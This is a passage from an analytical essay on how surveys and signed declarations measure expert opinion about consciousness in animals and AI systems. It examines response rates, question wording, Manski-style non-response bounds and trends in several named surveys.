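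The survey of AI researchers had by far the lowest response rate. Dreksler and colleagues sampled at random from a list of people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading machine-learning conferences or in one journal. A random sample of that size introduces little error, but 94% of the people who received the email did not respond, which could introduce a lot. To limit this, the researchers said in the invitation only that the survey concerned AI, and they offered each respondent the equivalent of 50 US dollars. In the invented example of the 1,000 consciousness researchers, believers answered more often because the topic interested them. AI researchers could not decide on that basis until they opened the questionnaire, although 80 of the 582 who started it did not finish. The payment should also have attracted some people with no interest in consciousness.

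### What philosophers and conference-goers said about animals

Bourget and Chalmers asked, "For which groups are some members conscious?" Respondents could accept or reject each group, lean one way or the other, or give a different kind of answer. Five years later, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers asked almost the same question, but gave respondents nine boxes to tick and no way to reject a group or say they were undecided.

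| Group | Philosophers, 2020: accept | Philosophers, 2020: reject | All respondents, 2025: ticked | Philosophers only, 2025: ticked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95% | 0.2% | 99% | 100% |
| Cats | 89% | 4% | 92% | 94% |
| Fish | 65% | 15% | 74% | 81% |
| Flies | 35% | 38% | 48% | 46% |
| Worms | 24% | 47% | 41% | 32% |
| Plants | 7% | 80% | 21% | 11% |
| Particles | 2% | 89% | 5% | 3% |
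| Current AI systems | 3% | 82% | 6% | 7% |
| Future AI systems | 39% | 27% | 39% | 43% |

The percentage of respondents who accepted a claim doesn't show how many rejected it. In 2020, 35% of philosophers accepted that some flies are conscious, 38% denied it, and 27% did neither. For fish, 65% accepted it and only 15% denied it, a ratio of more than four to one.

In 2025, 128 of the 247 respondents left the box for flies blank. If they divided in the same proportions as the philosophers who did not accept fly consciousness in 2020, about 75 of them meant no and about 53 were undecided. The 119 people who ticked the box would then outnumber those who meant no by roughly three to two, and "about half" would be a misleading summary. This can't be checked, and the 2025 respondents, who were mostly not philosophers, may have divided quite differently. But their answers on newborn babies suggest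 that many were undecided. That question, unlike the one on flies, had an "agnostic/other" option, and 16% chose it, compared with 9% who said no.

The words "some members" also make the question easier to accept than it appears, because one conscious species is enough for a yes. "Worms" covers animals as different as earthworms and microscopic roundworms, and a respondent who was thinking only of the more complex ones would tick the same box as one who meant them all. Readers can't tell from the 74% whether researchers think a particular farmed fish is conscious.

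The figure for plants is harder to interpret. A fifth of respondents in 2025 ticked "plants", including 22% of the neuroscientists and 11% of the philosophers. Some of them may believe that consciousness is very widespread in nature, but only 5% ticked "particles", so that view cannot account for most of the answers. Some respondents may instead have used "conscious" in the looser sense of merely recognising stimuli. Philosophers would be less likely to do this, because they spend more time on the phrase "something it is like". If the looser sense explains part of the figure for plants, it probably raised the figures for worms and flies too.

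Disciplines differed little on most of the list. Psychologists were slightly more likely than others to include flies (49%) and worms (44%), while philosophers were the most likely to include future AI systems. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's table shows that philosophers and neuroscientists included flies at nearly the same rate, although they write that philosophers were less willing to do so than neuroscientists and psychologists. The difference between the two conferences was somewhat larger, with 43% selecting flies in New York and 52% at the ASSC, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

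A bigger gap separated people who had written about infants from everyone else. Of the 55 infant specialists, 33% ticked "flies" and 22% ticked "worms", compared with 53% and 47% of the other 192 respondents. The surveyors corrected for the number of comparisons, because comparing dozens of answers across several groups will produce a few large gaps by chance. After the correction, none of the differences by field or expertise was statistically significant, so the gap is not good evidence that studying one hard case of consciousness makes people more careful about others. The surveyors had not set out to test any hypothesis, and they advise caution.

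About a fifth of respondents withheld their email address, so some of them could have answered more than once without detection. One person who did give an address had answered twice, and the surveyors dropped the second response. They also compared the anonymous answers with the named ones. After correction, the only difference they found was that anonymous respondents were less likely to tick "agnostic/other" on the question about theories of consciousness. There is no sign that anonymous respondents were bolder or more sceptical about animals, but with only about 50 of them, the surveyors could well have missed a gap of ten percentage points on flies.

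Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers defined no term in their survey except consciousness, because other definitions would have been controversial, and they accept that respondents may have understood the other terms in different ways. They would like future surveys to include clinicians and more people from outside the West. Bourget and Chalmers likewise acknowledge that the questions and respondents in their own survey came largely from the English-speaking, analytic tradition of philosophy.

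### A scale in place of boxes

Francken and colleagues used five-point scales from "definitely yes" to "definitely not" and counted the top two points as a yes. By that count, nearly all respondents thought monkeys were conscious, and about nine in ten thought dogs were. Octopuses also ranked above human babies, whom 79.9% thought conscious. The figures were 77% for bats, 61.5% for fish, 26.2% for worms and 8% for trees.

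Their definition differs from the one in the later survey. They told respondents to consider only "conscious content", meaning what one is conscious of when one is conscious, as opposed to one's level of wakefulness. They did not define phenomenal consciousness, on the grounds that people in the field already use the term, but their results give a reason to doubt that everyone used it in the same way. They asked whether people experience more than they can report or reason about, which is close to asking whether phenomenal consciousness is separate from cognition, and 60.6% said yes. Respondents who think experience requires cognitive access will look for that access in a fish, and the others will look for something else, so the two groups may disagree about whether fish are conscious without disagreeing about any fact concerning fish.

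The largest drop between neighbouring animals on the list came between fish and worms. Francken and colleagues warn that this could be an artefact of not asking about insects, rather than a sign that researchers see an important boundary there. In the PhilPapers results, flies fall between fish and worms, and the decline is more gradual.

They also defined consensus as more than 75% of respondents answering yes or more than 75% answering no. Fish did not reach that threshold. Under the same rule, the 2025 answers would show consensus on fish at the ASSC, where 76% ticked the box, but not in New York, where 72% did. The figures are close enough that a few people skipping the form could change the outcome, so a threshold of this kind is best treated as a convenient way to summarise results.

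### Whether views have become more inclusive

Unlike the New York Declaration's list of names, the surveys allow comparisons over time, and they seem to support Birch's view that attitudes are changing. Between 2018–19 and 2025, acceptance of consciousness at the ASSC rose from about 60% to 76% for fish and from 26% to 46% for worms. Among philosophers, it rose between 2020 and 2025 from 65% to 81% for fish and from 35% to 46% for flies. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers think the ASSC figures tend to suggest a trend toward more inclusive views, but they say the rise among philosophers may reflect either the passage of time or a difference in who responded.

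The gaps are large, and chance alone is unlikely to have produced them. But nobody asked the same people the same question twice.

The wording of the ASSC surveys changed in several ways between 2018–19 and 2025. In the earlier survey, respondents placed "fish" and "worm" on a scale, while in 2025 they ticked a box if they thought some fish or some worms were conscious. A researcher who thinks a few worms are conscious might answer "probably not" in the first survey and tick the box in the second. The 2025 preamble also included an instruction to mark any answer respondents leaned toward. The earlier scale had a midpoint for undecided respondents, but in 2025 they had to either tick the box or leave it blank. If some of them ticked it, the figure would rise even though nobody had changed their mind.

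The 2025 question about newborns provides some indirect evidence that the format matters, because it did offer an agnostic option and acceptance did not rise. Among philosophers, acceptance was 83% in both 2020 and 2025. At the ASSC, it fell from 80% to 72%, though the earlier question referred to babies and the later one to newborns, which are a harder case. These results are consistent with the missing option having inflated the animal figures, but also with opinion having changed about animals and not about infants. They therefore show only that a change of format could explain part of the rise.

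The answers about adult humans serve as a control for the comparison among philosophers. Acceptance of consciousness in adult humans rose from 95% to 100% in five years, though presumably few philosophers changed their minds. Almost nobody had rejected it in 2020. The other 5% had given a different kind of answer, such as declining to take a side, which the later survey's tick-boxes did not allow. Leaving out a similar 5% would raise the 2020 figure for fish to about 69% and reduce the gap to be explained from about 16 points to 12.

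Much of the remainder could be due to which philosophers were surveyed. The 2020 group included ethicists, logicians and historians from thousands of departmental posts. The 2025 group was 72 people who had chosen to attend a conference on consciousness, so there is no reason to expect them to resemble the profession. For two-thirds of them, the conference was about consciousness in infants.

Another PhilPapers result makes a rapid change of mind less likely. Bourget and Chalmers had also asked 30 of their questions in 2009, and they could follow the people who answered both times. Most of the shifts over those eleven years were under two percentage points. The question about which beings are conscious was new in 2020, so the stability of its answers is unknown, and new experiments on bees or octopuses might change people's minds in a way that thought experiments do not. Still, a 12-point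 shift on fish among philosophers in general in five years would be unusual. Opinion in a profession can also change as younger members replace older ones, but that usually takes longer.

The ASSC populations are closer, since both samples came from the society's meetings. Seniority probably doesn't explain the difference, because Francken and colleagues found that junior and senior researchers generally gave similar answers. But Francken and colleagues excluded people who said they did not study consciousness, while Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers kept everyone, and about a fifth of their ASSC respondents had never written about the subject. The later survey was also mostly about infants, so it may have attracted people already inclined to attribute consciousness generously.

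The ratings of theories show why none of these comparisons should be read too literally. Between the two ASSC surveys, the share calling higher-order theories promising fell from 51% to 23%, and the share for predictive processing fell from 58% to 32%. (Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in it. Predictive processing holds that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input.) In 2018–19 respondents rated each theory separately, whereas in 2025 they picked out the ones they found "most promising". This change seems a likelier explanation than half the supporters of both approaches giving them up in six years, and Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers also suspect the format. If a change of wording can halve support for a theory, it could plausibly account for a good part of the 16-point rise for fish.

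Opinion may really have shifted, and both comparisons pointing the same way is some evidence that it did. To find out how far, someone would need to ask the 2025 question, unchanged, at a later ASSC meeting, or send the 2020 question to the PhilPapers list.

### Current and future AI systems

Very few respondents in these surveys thought that existing AI systems were conscious. In 2025, 14 of the 247 conference-goers chose that answer, and in 2020 only 3% of philosophers accepted the claim, while 82% rejected it. Even these two figures are not quite comparable, because "current AI systems" referred to different systems in 2020 and 2025.

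Francken and colleagues found that 67.1% of their respondents thought machines could have consciousness. At the same society's meeting in 2025, 41% ticked "future AI systems". This difference is not good evidence that researchers have become more sceptical about machines, because the questions differed. Someone who thinks conscious machines are possible but will never be built would say yes to the earlier question and leave the later box blank. Among philosophers in 2020, 39% accepted that some future AI systems are conscious, 27% rejected it, and about a third did neither. It would be accurate to report either that most philosophers did not accept this view or that more accepted it than rejected it.

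Dreksler and colleagues avoided some of these problems by asking for probabilities. In May 2024, they surveyed AI researchers and defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own viewpoint, with sights, sounds, pleasure and pain as examples. The 2025 conference survey defined consciousness in essentially the same way. Dreksler and colleagues also asked the same questions of 825 US adults, recruited through the survey platform Prolific to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

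Respondents saw one of two versions of the forecasting question. In one version, they gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a fixed date.

| Date | AI researchers, median | AI researchers, middle half of answers | US public, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 0% to 10% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 5% to 60% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 30% to 95% | 60% |

These figures are credences, so the 1% for 2024 means that the typical researcher gave a 1% chance that AI was conscious, not that one researcher in a hundred thought it was. The middle column shows how widely these credences varied, which tick-box answers would not have recorded. At least a quarter of the researchers put the chance that a conscious AI system already existed at 10% or more, and at least a quarter put it at zero. For 2100, the middle half of the answers covers most of the scale.

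In the other version, respondents gave the year by which the probability would reach a fixed level. The researchers' median answers were 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2100 for a 90% chance. The last answer doesn't fit well with the table, which gives a median probability of 70% for 2100. Dreksler and colleagues note that people asked for a year could not answer "never", which may have made their forecasts earlier. When they fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and compared the dates at which the curves reached 50%, the two versions did not differ significantly. The wording therefore seems to have little effect on the middle of the forecast but more on the upper end.

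They also asked how likely it was that no AI system would ever have subjective experience. The median answer was 10% among the researchers and 25% among the public. The researchers' answers again varied widely, with at least a quarter of them putting the chance at 50% or more.

These figures suggest that AI researchers are more confident about conscious machines than attendees of the consciousness conferences. At least half of the AI researchers who saw the fixed-date version gave a probability of 70% or higher for 2100, whereas only 39% of attendees ticked "future AI systems", which had no time limit. This might reflect a real difference between people who build AI and people who study consciousness. It might equally arise because 94% of the AI researchers did not answer, or because one group moved a slider and the other ticked a box. The 67% that Francken and colleagues found among consciousness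 researchers is a further reason to give the difference little weight.

Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that the AI researchers they surveyed may understand mental terms differently from specialists on the mind, and that many may never have thought about the question before, in which case their answers could easily change. Mentioning pleasure and pain in the definition may also have made people more sceptical than a definition limited to perception would have. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying philosophers of mind and neuroscientists for comparison, along with the people who build the most advanced systems, whom their general sample did not single out. The respondents also seem to see limits to their own expertise. When asked whose expertise would matter in deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience, 77% of the AI researchers rated technical AI experts as very or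 extremely important, and 75% said the same of neuroscientists and psychologists.

AI systems have become far more capable since May 2024, so the forecasts may be out of date, though it isn't obvious that greater capability alone would have changed them. The researchers considered 13 tasks, including holding a convincing online conversation, developing a scientific theory and working as a therapist. There was no task for which a majority thought an AI system would need subjective experience to match a skilled human. On that view, learning to do all 13 would not in itself be a reason to think a system conscious.

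Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to guess what other respondents had said. AI researchers who had given a probability for 2034 guessed that their colleagues' median would be 50%, but it was 25%. In the version with fixed probabilities, they guessed their colleagues' median year almost exactly. So people who work in a field can be badly wrong about what their colleagues think, even on a question they have just answered themselves. The New York organisers relied on their knowledge of colleagues' views when they wrote of "wide agreement".

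## Surveys of volunteers and hand-picked experts

The surveys of philosophers and conference-goers did not count animal behaviour researchers separately. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) surveyed 100 of these researchers in *Animal emotions and consciousness*. All were volunteers, and there is no way to tell how many of their colleagues saw the invitation and ignored it.

The team emailed the administrators of every department in the US News & World Report list of best graduate programmes in four fields, including neuroscience and ecology, and asked them to pass the survey on. They also posted it on Twitter. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many administrators forwarded the email or how many people read the posts. The posts outlined the kinds of question in the survey, so researchers who considered animal emotions a waste of time could have decided not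 to take it.

Zipple and his co-authors kept answers only from people who finished the survey and passed a basic test of good faith, ascribing emotions to most humans. Emory University's *A Snapshot of Scientific Thought on Emotions in Animals* (2024) lists the 100 respondents as 45 graduate students, 28 faculty members, 20 postdocs and seven others, including two undergraduates. Nearly two-thirds of respondents called themselves behavioural ecologists, and 69 had email addresses from North or Central America.

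### Self-awareness instead of experience

Zipple and colleagues told respondents that consciousness meant self-awareness, or an animal's awareness of its own existence. This definition is stricter than subjective experience. A crab that feels pain but is not aware of itself would be conscious in the sense used by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, but not under this definition.

Respondents said whether "none", "some", "most", or "all or nearly all" members of each of eight animal groups were conscious. The share who answered "most" or "all or nearly all" was 92% for nonhuman primates, 73% for other mammals, 64% for cephalopods and 61% for birds. For insects, 51% said at least some were conscious.

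The insect figure isn't comparable with the other four, because respondents could answer "some" if they thought even one insect species was self-aware. On emotions, 67% ascribed them to at least some insects, but only 25% to most or nearly all. A journalist could report either number as the share of experts who think insects have emotions.

The 2025 conference survey also asked about "some members", so the 48% who ticked "flies" there should be compared with the 51%. It is a little surprising that the figures are so close, since self-awareness should be harder to find in an insect than experience. But insects include bees, whose behaviour is more elaborate than a fly's, and some respondents may have answered using their usual idea of consciousness.

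The answers about emotions do not measure subjective experience cleanly either. Zipple and colleagues left "emotion" undefined so that respondents would supply a definition, and of the 81 who did, 56% mentioned subjective experience, feelings or something similar. Respondents also ascribed emotions more readily than consciousness (78% versus 61% for birds). The team found this hard to explain because 65% of respondents had said that consciousness was at least somewhat necessary for emotion. They suggest that their strict definition of consciousness may be responsible. That may well be right, but the respondents who did not think consciousness necessary were numerous enough to produce the 17-point gap on their own.

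Cephalopods scored slightly higher than birds, although only two of the 100 respondents studied cephalopods and 43 studied birds. Zipple and colleagues wonder whether books and films such as *My Octopus Teacher* influenced respondents, or whether researchers had noticed that cephalopods increasingly get legal protection in laboratories. If either is right, the 64% partly reflects impressions that animal researchers formed outside their own work.

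The team also asked what had influenced people's judgements about emotions. Closeness to humans was at least somewhat important to 68% of respondents, yet 81% said that an animal did not need to be close to humans to have emotions. The paper treats this as a sign of bias, but a respondent could consistently see kinship with humans as evidence of emotion without thinking it a requirement. Similarly, a fever is a reason to suspect flu even though people can have flu without one.

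### Counting only the confident answers

Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("certain"). Zipple and colleagues used these ratings to estimate what the results would be if only confident people had answered. For each question about emotions, they dropped every answer with a confidence of 3 or lower and calculated the share of the remaining answers that ascribed emotions to most or nearly all of the group. Someone who was sure about birds but unsure about fish was therefore counted only for birds.

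| Group | Average confidence | Ascribing emotions, all answers | Ascribing emotions, confident answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals other than primates | 4.2 | 89% | 96% |
| Birds | 3.7 | 78% | 95% |
| Cephalopods | 3.2 | 73% | 95% |
| Fish | 2.9 | 52% | 81% |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 2.8 | 49% | 85% |
| Insects | 2.5 | 25% | 45% |
| Other invertebrates | 2.4 | 21% | 38% |

These figures are all about emotions, and nobody should quote them as shares of researchers who think the animals are conscious.

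The shares rise among confident respondents because most people who did not ascribe emotions to a group were unsure about it. Suppose that 30 of the 100 respondents were confident about fish. At 81%, about 24 of them ascribed emotions to most fish. Since 52 people did so overall, the other 28 or so were among the 70 less confident respondents, a share of 40%. Excluding those 70 therefore removes about 42 people who did not ascribe emotions to most fish and about 28 who did. Average confidence about insects was only 2.5, so the 45% for insects probably comes from rather few people.

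Zipple and colleagues think that scientists who are unsure whether a group of animals has emotions or consciousness tend to assume that it does not. Their main statistical evidence is that, across the eight groups, average confidence closely predicts how widely respondents ascribed emotions (an R² of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect). But both measures also fall with distance from humans, so the eight averages could correlate this closely however unsure individuals answered. The table is better evidence because it compares people judging the same animals.

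The pattern may, however, have causes other than caution about the evidence. The published data record four answers, from "none" to "all or nearly all", with no code for "don't know". An ornithologist who has read one convincing study of a fish, and knows nothing about the other species, would sensibly choose "some". She then appears in the table among those who did not ascribe emotions to most fish, although she has not denied that most fish have them. Respondents who know a group well may also be more confident about it and more impressed by it. Zipple, Hazelwood and colleagues (2026) have made every respondent's anonymised answers and confidence scores public, so anyone can repeat the calculation with a different cut-off or separate the "some" answers from the "none" answers.

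The team chose the cut-off to represent people who might argue about animal emotions in public, for instance in a scientific paper. On that assumption, published opinion would attribute emotions to animals considerably more often than researchers in the field do. Researchers were almost evenly divided over whether fish have emotions, but in published opinion four in five would say they do.

The assumption is probably too strong, judging by answers to another question in the survey. When asked whether they would feel comfortable describing their beliefs about animal emotions and consciousness at a professional meeting, 74% of respondents agreed and 12% disagreed. Average confidence about fish was 2.9, so many of that 74% must have been unsure about fish but still willing to talk. Those who strongly agreed were more confident, averaging 3.6 across the groups, compared with 3.0 for those who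 somewhat agreed and 2.9 for everyone else. Public discussion is therefore probably distorted in the direction the table shows, but to a lesser degree, although publishing a paper takes more commitment than speaking at a meeting. The 12% aren't necessarily all sceptics, since someone who believes that insects have emotions might be just as reluctant to say so.

### What the check for bias can rule out

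Of the 100 respondents, 45 were graduate students, and younger researchers might be readier than faculty to attribute emotions or consciousness to animals. Zipple and colleagues therefore compared students and postdocs with faculty, and neuroscientists with everyone else, on how many kinds of animal they credited with emotions or consciousness and how confident they were. None of the differences was statistically significant (p > 0.1 in every case).

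This makes it unlikely that the results depend heavily on the number of students, but a moderate difference between the two groups is still possible. With roughly 65 students and postdocs and 30 faculty members, a test like this would miss a true gap of 15 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question more often than not. The team's combined measure should be somewhat more sensitive than a single question, but the sample is still small.

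The check's other weakness is that it compares volunteers with volunteers, which a larger sample would not have fixed. In the invented example of the 1,000 consciousness researchers, believers were three times as likely to answer as everyone else. If the same thing happened among both students and faculty, the measured share of believers would be far too high in each group, but the check would not detect the error because the two results would match.

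Zipple and colleagues write in their methods section that they "ruled out" biases due to career stage or field, which is a stronger claim than their test supports. Elsewhere they are more cautious, assuming that their respondents represent researchers with a relatively strong interest in these questions, and perhaps not animal behaviour researchers in general. They also note that strong believers and strong disbelievers may both have been keener than average to take part. In the survey, 71% of respondents wanted the field to do more to encourage research on animal emotions, feelings and consciousness, which is consistent with a sample of interested people.

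Michel and colleagues had the same difficulty in 2018, when they advertised their survey of opinion about consciousness science on Facebook and Twitter for a little over two weeks. People hear about such a survey through the accounts they follow, so recruitment depends on existing networks. Hakwan Lau, who later criticized the New York Declaration, helped design the survey. The team argued that their respondents weren't uncritical supporters of the field, since 34% thought its work less rigorous than that of other fields and only 8% thought it more rigorous. This is somewhat reassuring, although people devoted to a subject often complain about its standards. The team also argued that a bias shared by all the respondents should largely cancel out when experts are compared with non-experts. This is right if the bias is equally strong in both groups, but social media may well select experts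 and non-experts differently.

### Comparing animal researchers with the public

*Consciousness and emotions in non-human animals*, a preprint by Jaeger, Leach and Zipple (2025), tests whether laypeople are more or less sceptical than experts about animal minds. It compares a nationally representative sample of 444 people in the United States with a sample of 100 "behavioral ecologists, evolutionary biologists, and other animal researchers". The abstract doesn't give the result, so it can't support a claim that either group is more sceptical.

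The 100 experts are very probably the ones from the 2024 survey. The abstract does not confirm this, but Zipple co-wrote both papers, both samples had 100 experts, and behavioural ecologists and evolutionary biologists were the two largest groups in the earlier one. The two papers should therefore count as one survey of animal researchers.

The design also compares members of the public chosen to match the country's population with researchers who volunteered because the subject appealed to them. If researchers interested in animal minds are more willing to attribute consciousness to animals, the survey will overstate their profession's willingness to do so, and some of any gap between the two groups will come from recruitment.

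### Sixty-seven selected respondents on digital minds

A further problem for surveys about AI is that very few people specialise in the subject. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) therefore chose their respondents. In February and March 2025 they surveyed 67 people, found through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations and professional contacts, and by approaching authors who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. Such a survey limits who can respond but has no sampling frame, so a response rate would show only what share of the chosen people agreed to take part.

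The survey defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, including AI systems and brain simulations. Respondents were asked to consider only digital minds whose capacity for welfare, meaning roughly how well or badly their lives could go, was at least about as great as a typical human's.

The median respondent gave a 90% probability that digital minds are possible in principle, and 73% that someone will create one at some point. Only eight of the 66 people who answered the second question put the probability below 50%. The median probability that someone will have created one rose from 4.5% for 2025 to 20% for 2030 and 40% for 2040. It reached 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100.

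The estimates for later dates mix opinions about consciousness with opinions about the future of civilisation. Many respondents lowered their estimates because a catastrophe might prevent anyone from building a digital mind. Someone quite sure that a computer could be conscious might still give 65% for 2100.

The answers for 2040 also varied considerably with the kind of expert.

| Self-described expertise | Respondents | Median probability of a digital mind by 2040 |
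|---|---|---|
| Digital minds research | 18 | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% |
| Philosophy, cognitive science and other academic fields | 20 | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% |

The overall median of 40% therefore depends on how many people from each group Caviola and Saad recruited. More forecasters and fewer digital minds researchers would probably have lowered it. Seven forecasters are too few to represent forecasters in general, but the table shows how much surveyors can influence the result by choosing the respondents.

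Caviola and Saad say their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Most respondents reported some connection to communities that take the idea seriously, such as the online forum LessWrong and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Caviola and Saad can't tell whether these communities attract people who already hold such views, amplify the views among members, or lead people to them through good arguments. David Chalmers, who helped run three of the surveys of defined groups, commented on this survey while they were developing it and later answered it himself.

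In PRISM's podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola gave a reason to worry less. The survey of AI researchers by Dreksler and colleagues, which he also worked on, produced very similar median forecasts of 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100.

The match is somewhat informative because the two teams recruited respondents in very different ways. But Caviola's claim that the other survey had "no selection effect" is too strong, given its 6% response rate. The surveys also asked about different things. Dreksler and colleagues asked about any subjective experience in AI systems, whereas the 67 hand-picked experts had to imagine welfare on a human scale but could include brain simulations. The answers were further apart on whether such AI or digital minds would ever exist. The AI researchers' median probability that no AI system would ever have subjective experience was 10%, while the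 hand-picked group's 73% leaves a 27% probability that digital minds never arrive.

The respondents also guessed how others in their own group would answer for 2040, and part of their payment depended on the accuracy of these guesses. The AI specialists' average guess was 32%, well below their actual median of 50%. Caviola and Saad consider several explanations, including that the respondents did not allow enough for how the survey had selected people like themselves. The forecasters guessed too high, at about 30% when their median was 15%.

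Caviola told PRISM that the aim was to repeat the survey with a larger pool of experts and look for trends. No later round seems to have appeared. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (September 2026), which argues against consciousness in present AI systems, still cites the 2025 figures. It uses them only to show that experts take future artificial consciousness seriously, and a survey of 67 selected people can support little more than that.

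### Volunteers who can say no

Open surveys and signed declarations both rely on volunteers, so a keen minority can dominate either one. However, it is easier to check who signed a public declaration than who answered an anonymous survey. The New York declaration's list of names, for example, shows that one signatory is a business librarian.

But volunteers who disagree can still record their disagreement by ticking "none". People who agree without much confidence can record their doubts too, which made the calculation with confident answers possible.

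One respondent to the survey by Zipple and colleagues denied consciousness to every group of animals except humans and commented, "As far as we know. I'm a scientist, I don't guess". This person would be missing from a declaration's list of signatures, as would everyone who had never heard of the declaration.

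## What can be inferred from a signature count or a response rate

Signature counts and survey percentages leave out everyone who did not sign or respond. A writer who uses 536 signatures, or an answer ticked by 79 of 153 respondents, to make a claim about a whole field has to assume something about the people left out.

The economist Charles Manski published a general method for this in 1989. An analyst fills in the missing answers twice, once as if everyone who didn't answer disagreed and once as if they all agreed. The true share must lie between the two results, which economists call worst-case bounds. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, point out that three statisticians had already used the same bounds in 1954 to show how much non-response might have distorted the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour.

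### What 536 signatures establish

If k of a field's N members have sincerely signed a declaration, the share of the field that agrees with it could be anywhere from k/N, if no one else agrees, to 100%, if everyone else does.

Nobody knows how many people belong to the field that the New York Declaration was meant to represent. If the field had 5,000 members, an invented figure, Birch's count of 536 signatories would mean that between 10.7% (536/5,000) and 100% of its members agreed with the declaration.

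The range is so wide because the number of signatures depends on two unknowns, the share of the field that agrees and the signing rate, which is the share of those who agree who sign. Many pairs of values give 536 when multiplied together and then by 5,000.

| Share of the field that agrees | People who agree | Signing rate that gives 536 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 536 | 100% |
| 30% | 1,500 | 35.7% |
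| 50% | 2,500 | 21.4% |
| 90% | 4,500 | 11.9% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 10.7% |

The organisers get 536 names if 90% of the field agree and about one in eight of those people sign, or if only 30% agree but more than a third of them sign. Someone who knows how academics usually treat such requests may find one case more believable, but that judgement would come from outside knowledge and not from the list.

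Collecting more signatures raises the lower limit on agreement but leaves the upper limit at 100%, because the list doesn't record dissenters. Between the launch and the highest count found, the total rose from about 40 to 570, which in a field of 5,000 would raise the lower limit from 0.8% to 11.4%. Dissenters sometimes publish elsewhere, and counting them can bring the upper limit down. Birch names five contemporary sceptics, and if all five belong to the field and reject the text, the upper limit falls to 99.9%.

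The lower limit also depends on the invented field size of 5,000. It would be 26.8% in a field of 2,000 and 2.7% in a field of 20,000. The calculation also counts every signatory as a member of the field, which the loose signing rules did not guarantee. If 100 of the 536 signatories were outsiders, the lower limit in a field of 5,000 would be 8.7%.

Signatures can establish majority endorsement more easily in a small group than in a large field. All 12 speakers and moderators on the launch conference's programme signed, so endorsement in that group was 100%. But to establish a bare majority in a field of 5,000, the organisers would need 2,501 signatures from its members, nearly five times as many as Birch counted.

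### Counting the boxes left blank

Suppose a survey is sent to N people, r answer, and y of those say yes. The share of all N who would say yes is at least y/N, if everyone who didn't answer would say no, and at most (N − r + y)/N, if they would all say yes.

Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers received answers from 153 of the 775 people registered for the 2025 ASSC meeting. For flies, 79 respondents ticked the box and 74 did not. The share of all registrants who would tick it is therefore between 10.2% (79/775), if none of the 622 who didn't respond would do so, and 90.5% (701/775), if all of them would. This range measures only willingness to tick the box, since a blank may mean "undecided" as well as "no".

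| Group | Ticked, of 153 | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of all 775 | Highest possible share of all 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 152 | 99% | 19.6% | 99.9% |
| Fish | 116 | 76% | 15.0% | 95.2% |
| Flies | 79 | 52% | 10.2% | 90.5% |
| Current AI systems | 7 | 5% | 0.9% | 81.2% |

The highest and lowest possible figures are 80.3 points apart in every row because 80.3% of registrants did not answer. A response rate alone can establish the size of this gap, regardless of the question or the answers. The gap is about 77 points for a question that every respondent answered in the 2020 survey of philosophers, and about 94 points for the survey of AI researchers.

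The survey's limits for flies are hardly more informative than the declaration's limits of 10.7% to 100%. Unlike signatures, however, blank boxes can lower the upper limit. Horowitz and Manski write this limit as 100% minus the share of the whole population known not to have the characteristic. For current AI systems, 146 people, or 18.8% of all registrants, answered the survey and left the box blank, so at most 81.2% of registrants would tick it. If the seven people who ticked the box had instead signed a declaration that current AI systems are conscious, and the 146 had not signed, the upper limit would be 100%.

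A survey with a response rate below 50% cannot show that a majority of the people invited hold any view unless the analyst makes assumptions about those who did not respond. In the COVID-19 survey by Vickers and colleagues, 33.9% of the invited scientists answered, and 93.2% of those who answered agreed. Agreement among all the invited scientists could therefore be anywhere from 31.6% to 97.7%.

The 19.6% in the first row of the table is an extreme worst case. It assumes that all 622 people who registered for a conference on consciousness but did not answer the survey would decline to say that any adult human is conscious, which nobody believes. The survey data alone rule out only values outside the limits, but people can justifiably rule out more on other grounds if they state those grounds.

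Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, want pollsters to report this uncertainty routinely. In one of their examples, a *New York Times* poll from the summer of 2024, pollsters called more than 113,000 people and surveyed 1,532 voters, a response rate of about 1.4%. The published margin of error was 2.8 points, but it covers only the chance variation in who was called. Dominitz and Manski's formula, which also includes the possible effect of non-response, gives a margin of about 49 points.

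If nothing is known about the people who did not respond, Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint between the limits, which minimizes the largest possible error. For flies, the midpoint is 50.3%, close to the 51.6% among respondents. For current AI systems it is 41%, although fewer than 5% of respondents ticked the box. The 41% figure may be the safest estimate for someone who knows nothing about the nonrespondents, but it is a poor guess for anyone familiar with consciousness researchers. Dominitz and Manski's estimates for pollsters with partial knowledge of nonrespondents are more useful here.

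### How far a modest bias can move a result

The worst case assumes that silent people all think alike. In reality, people who answer probably differ from the others to a smaller extent, and it would help to know how much damage a small difference does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this:

error = correlation between answering and opinion × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of opinion

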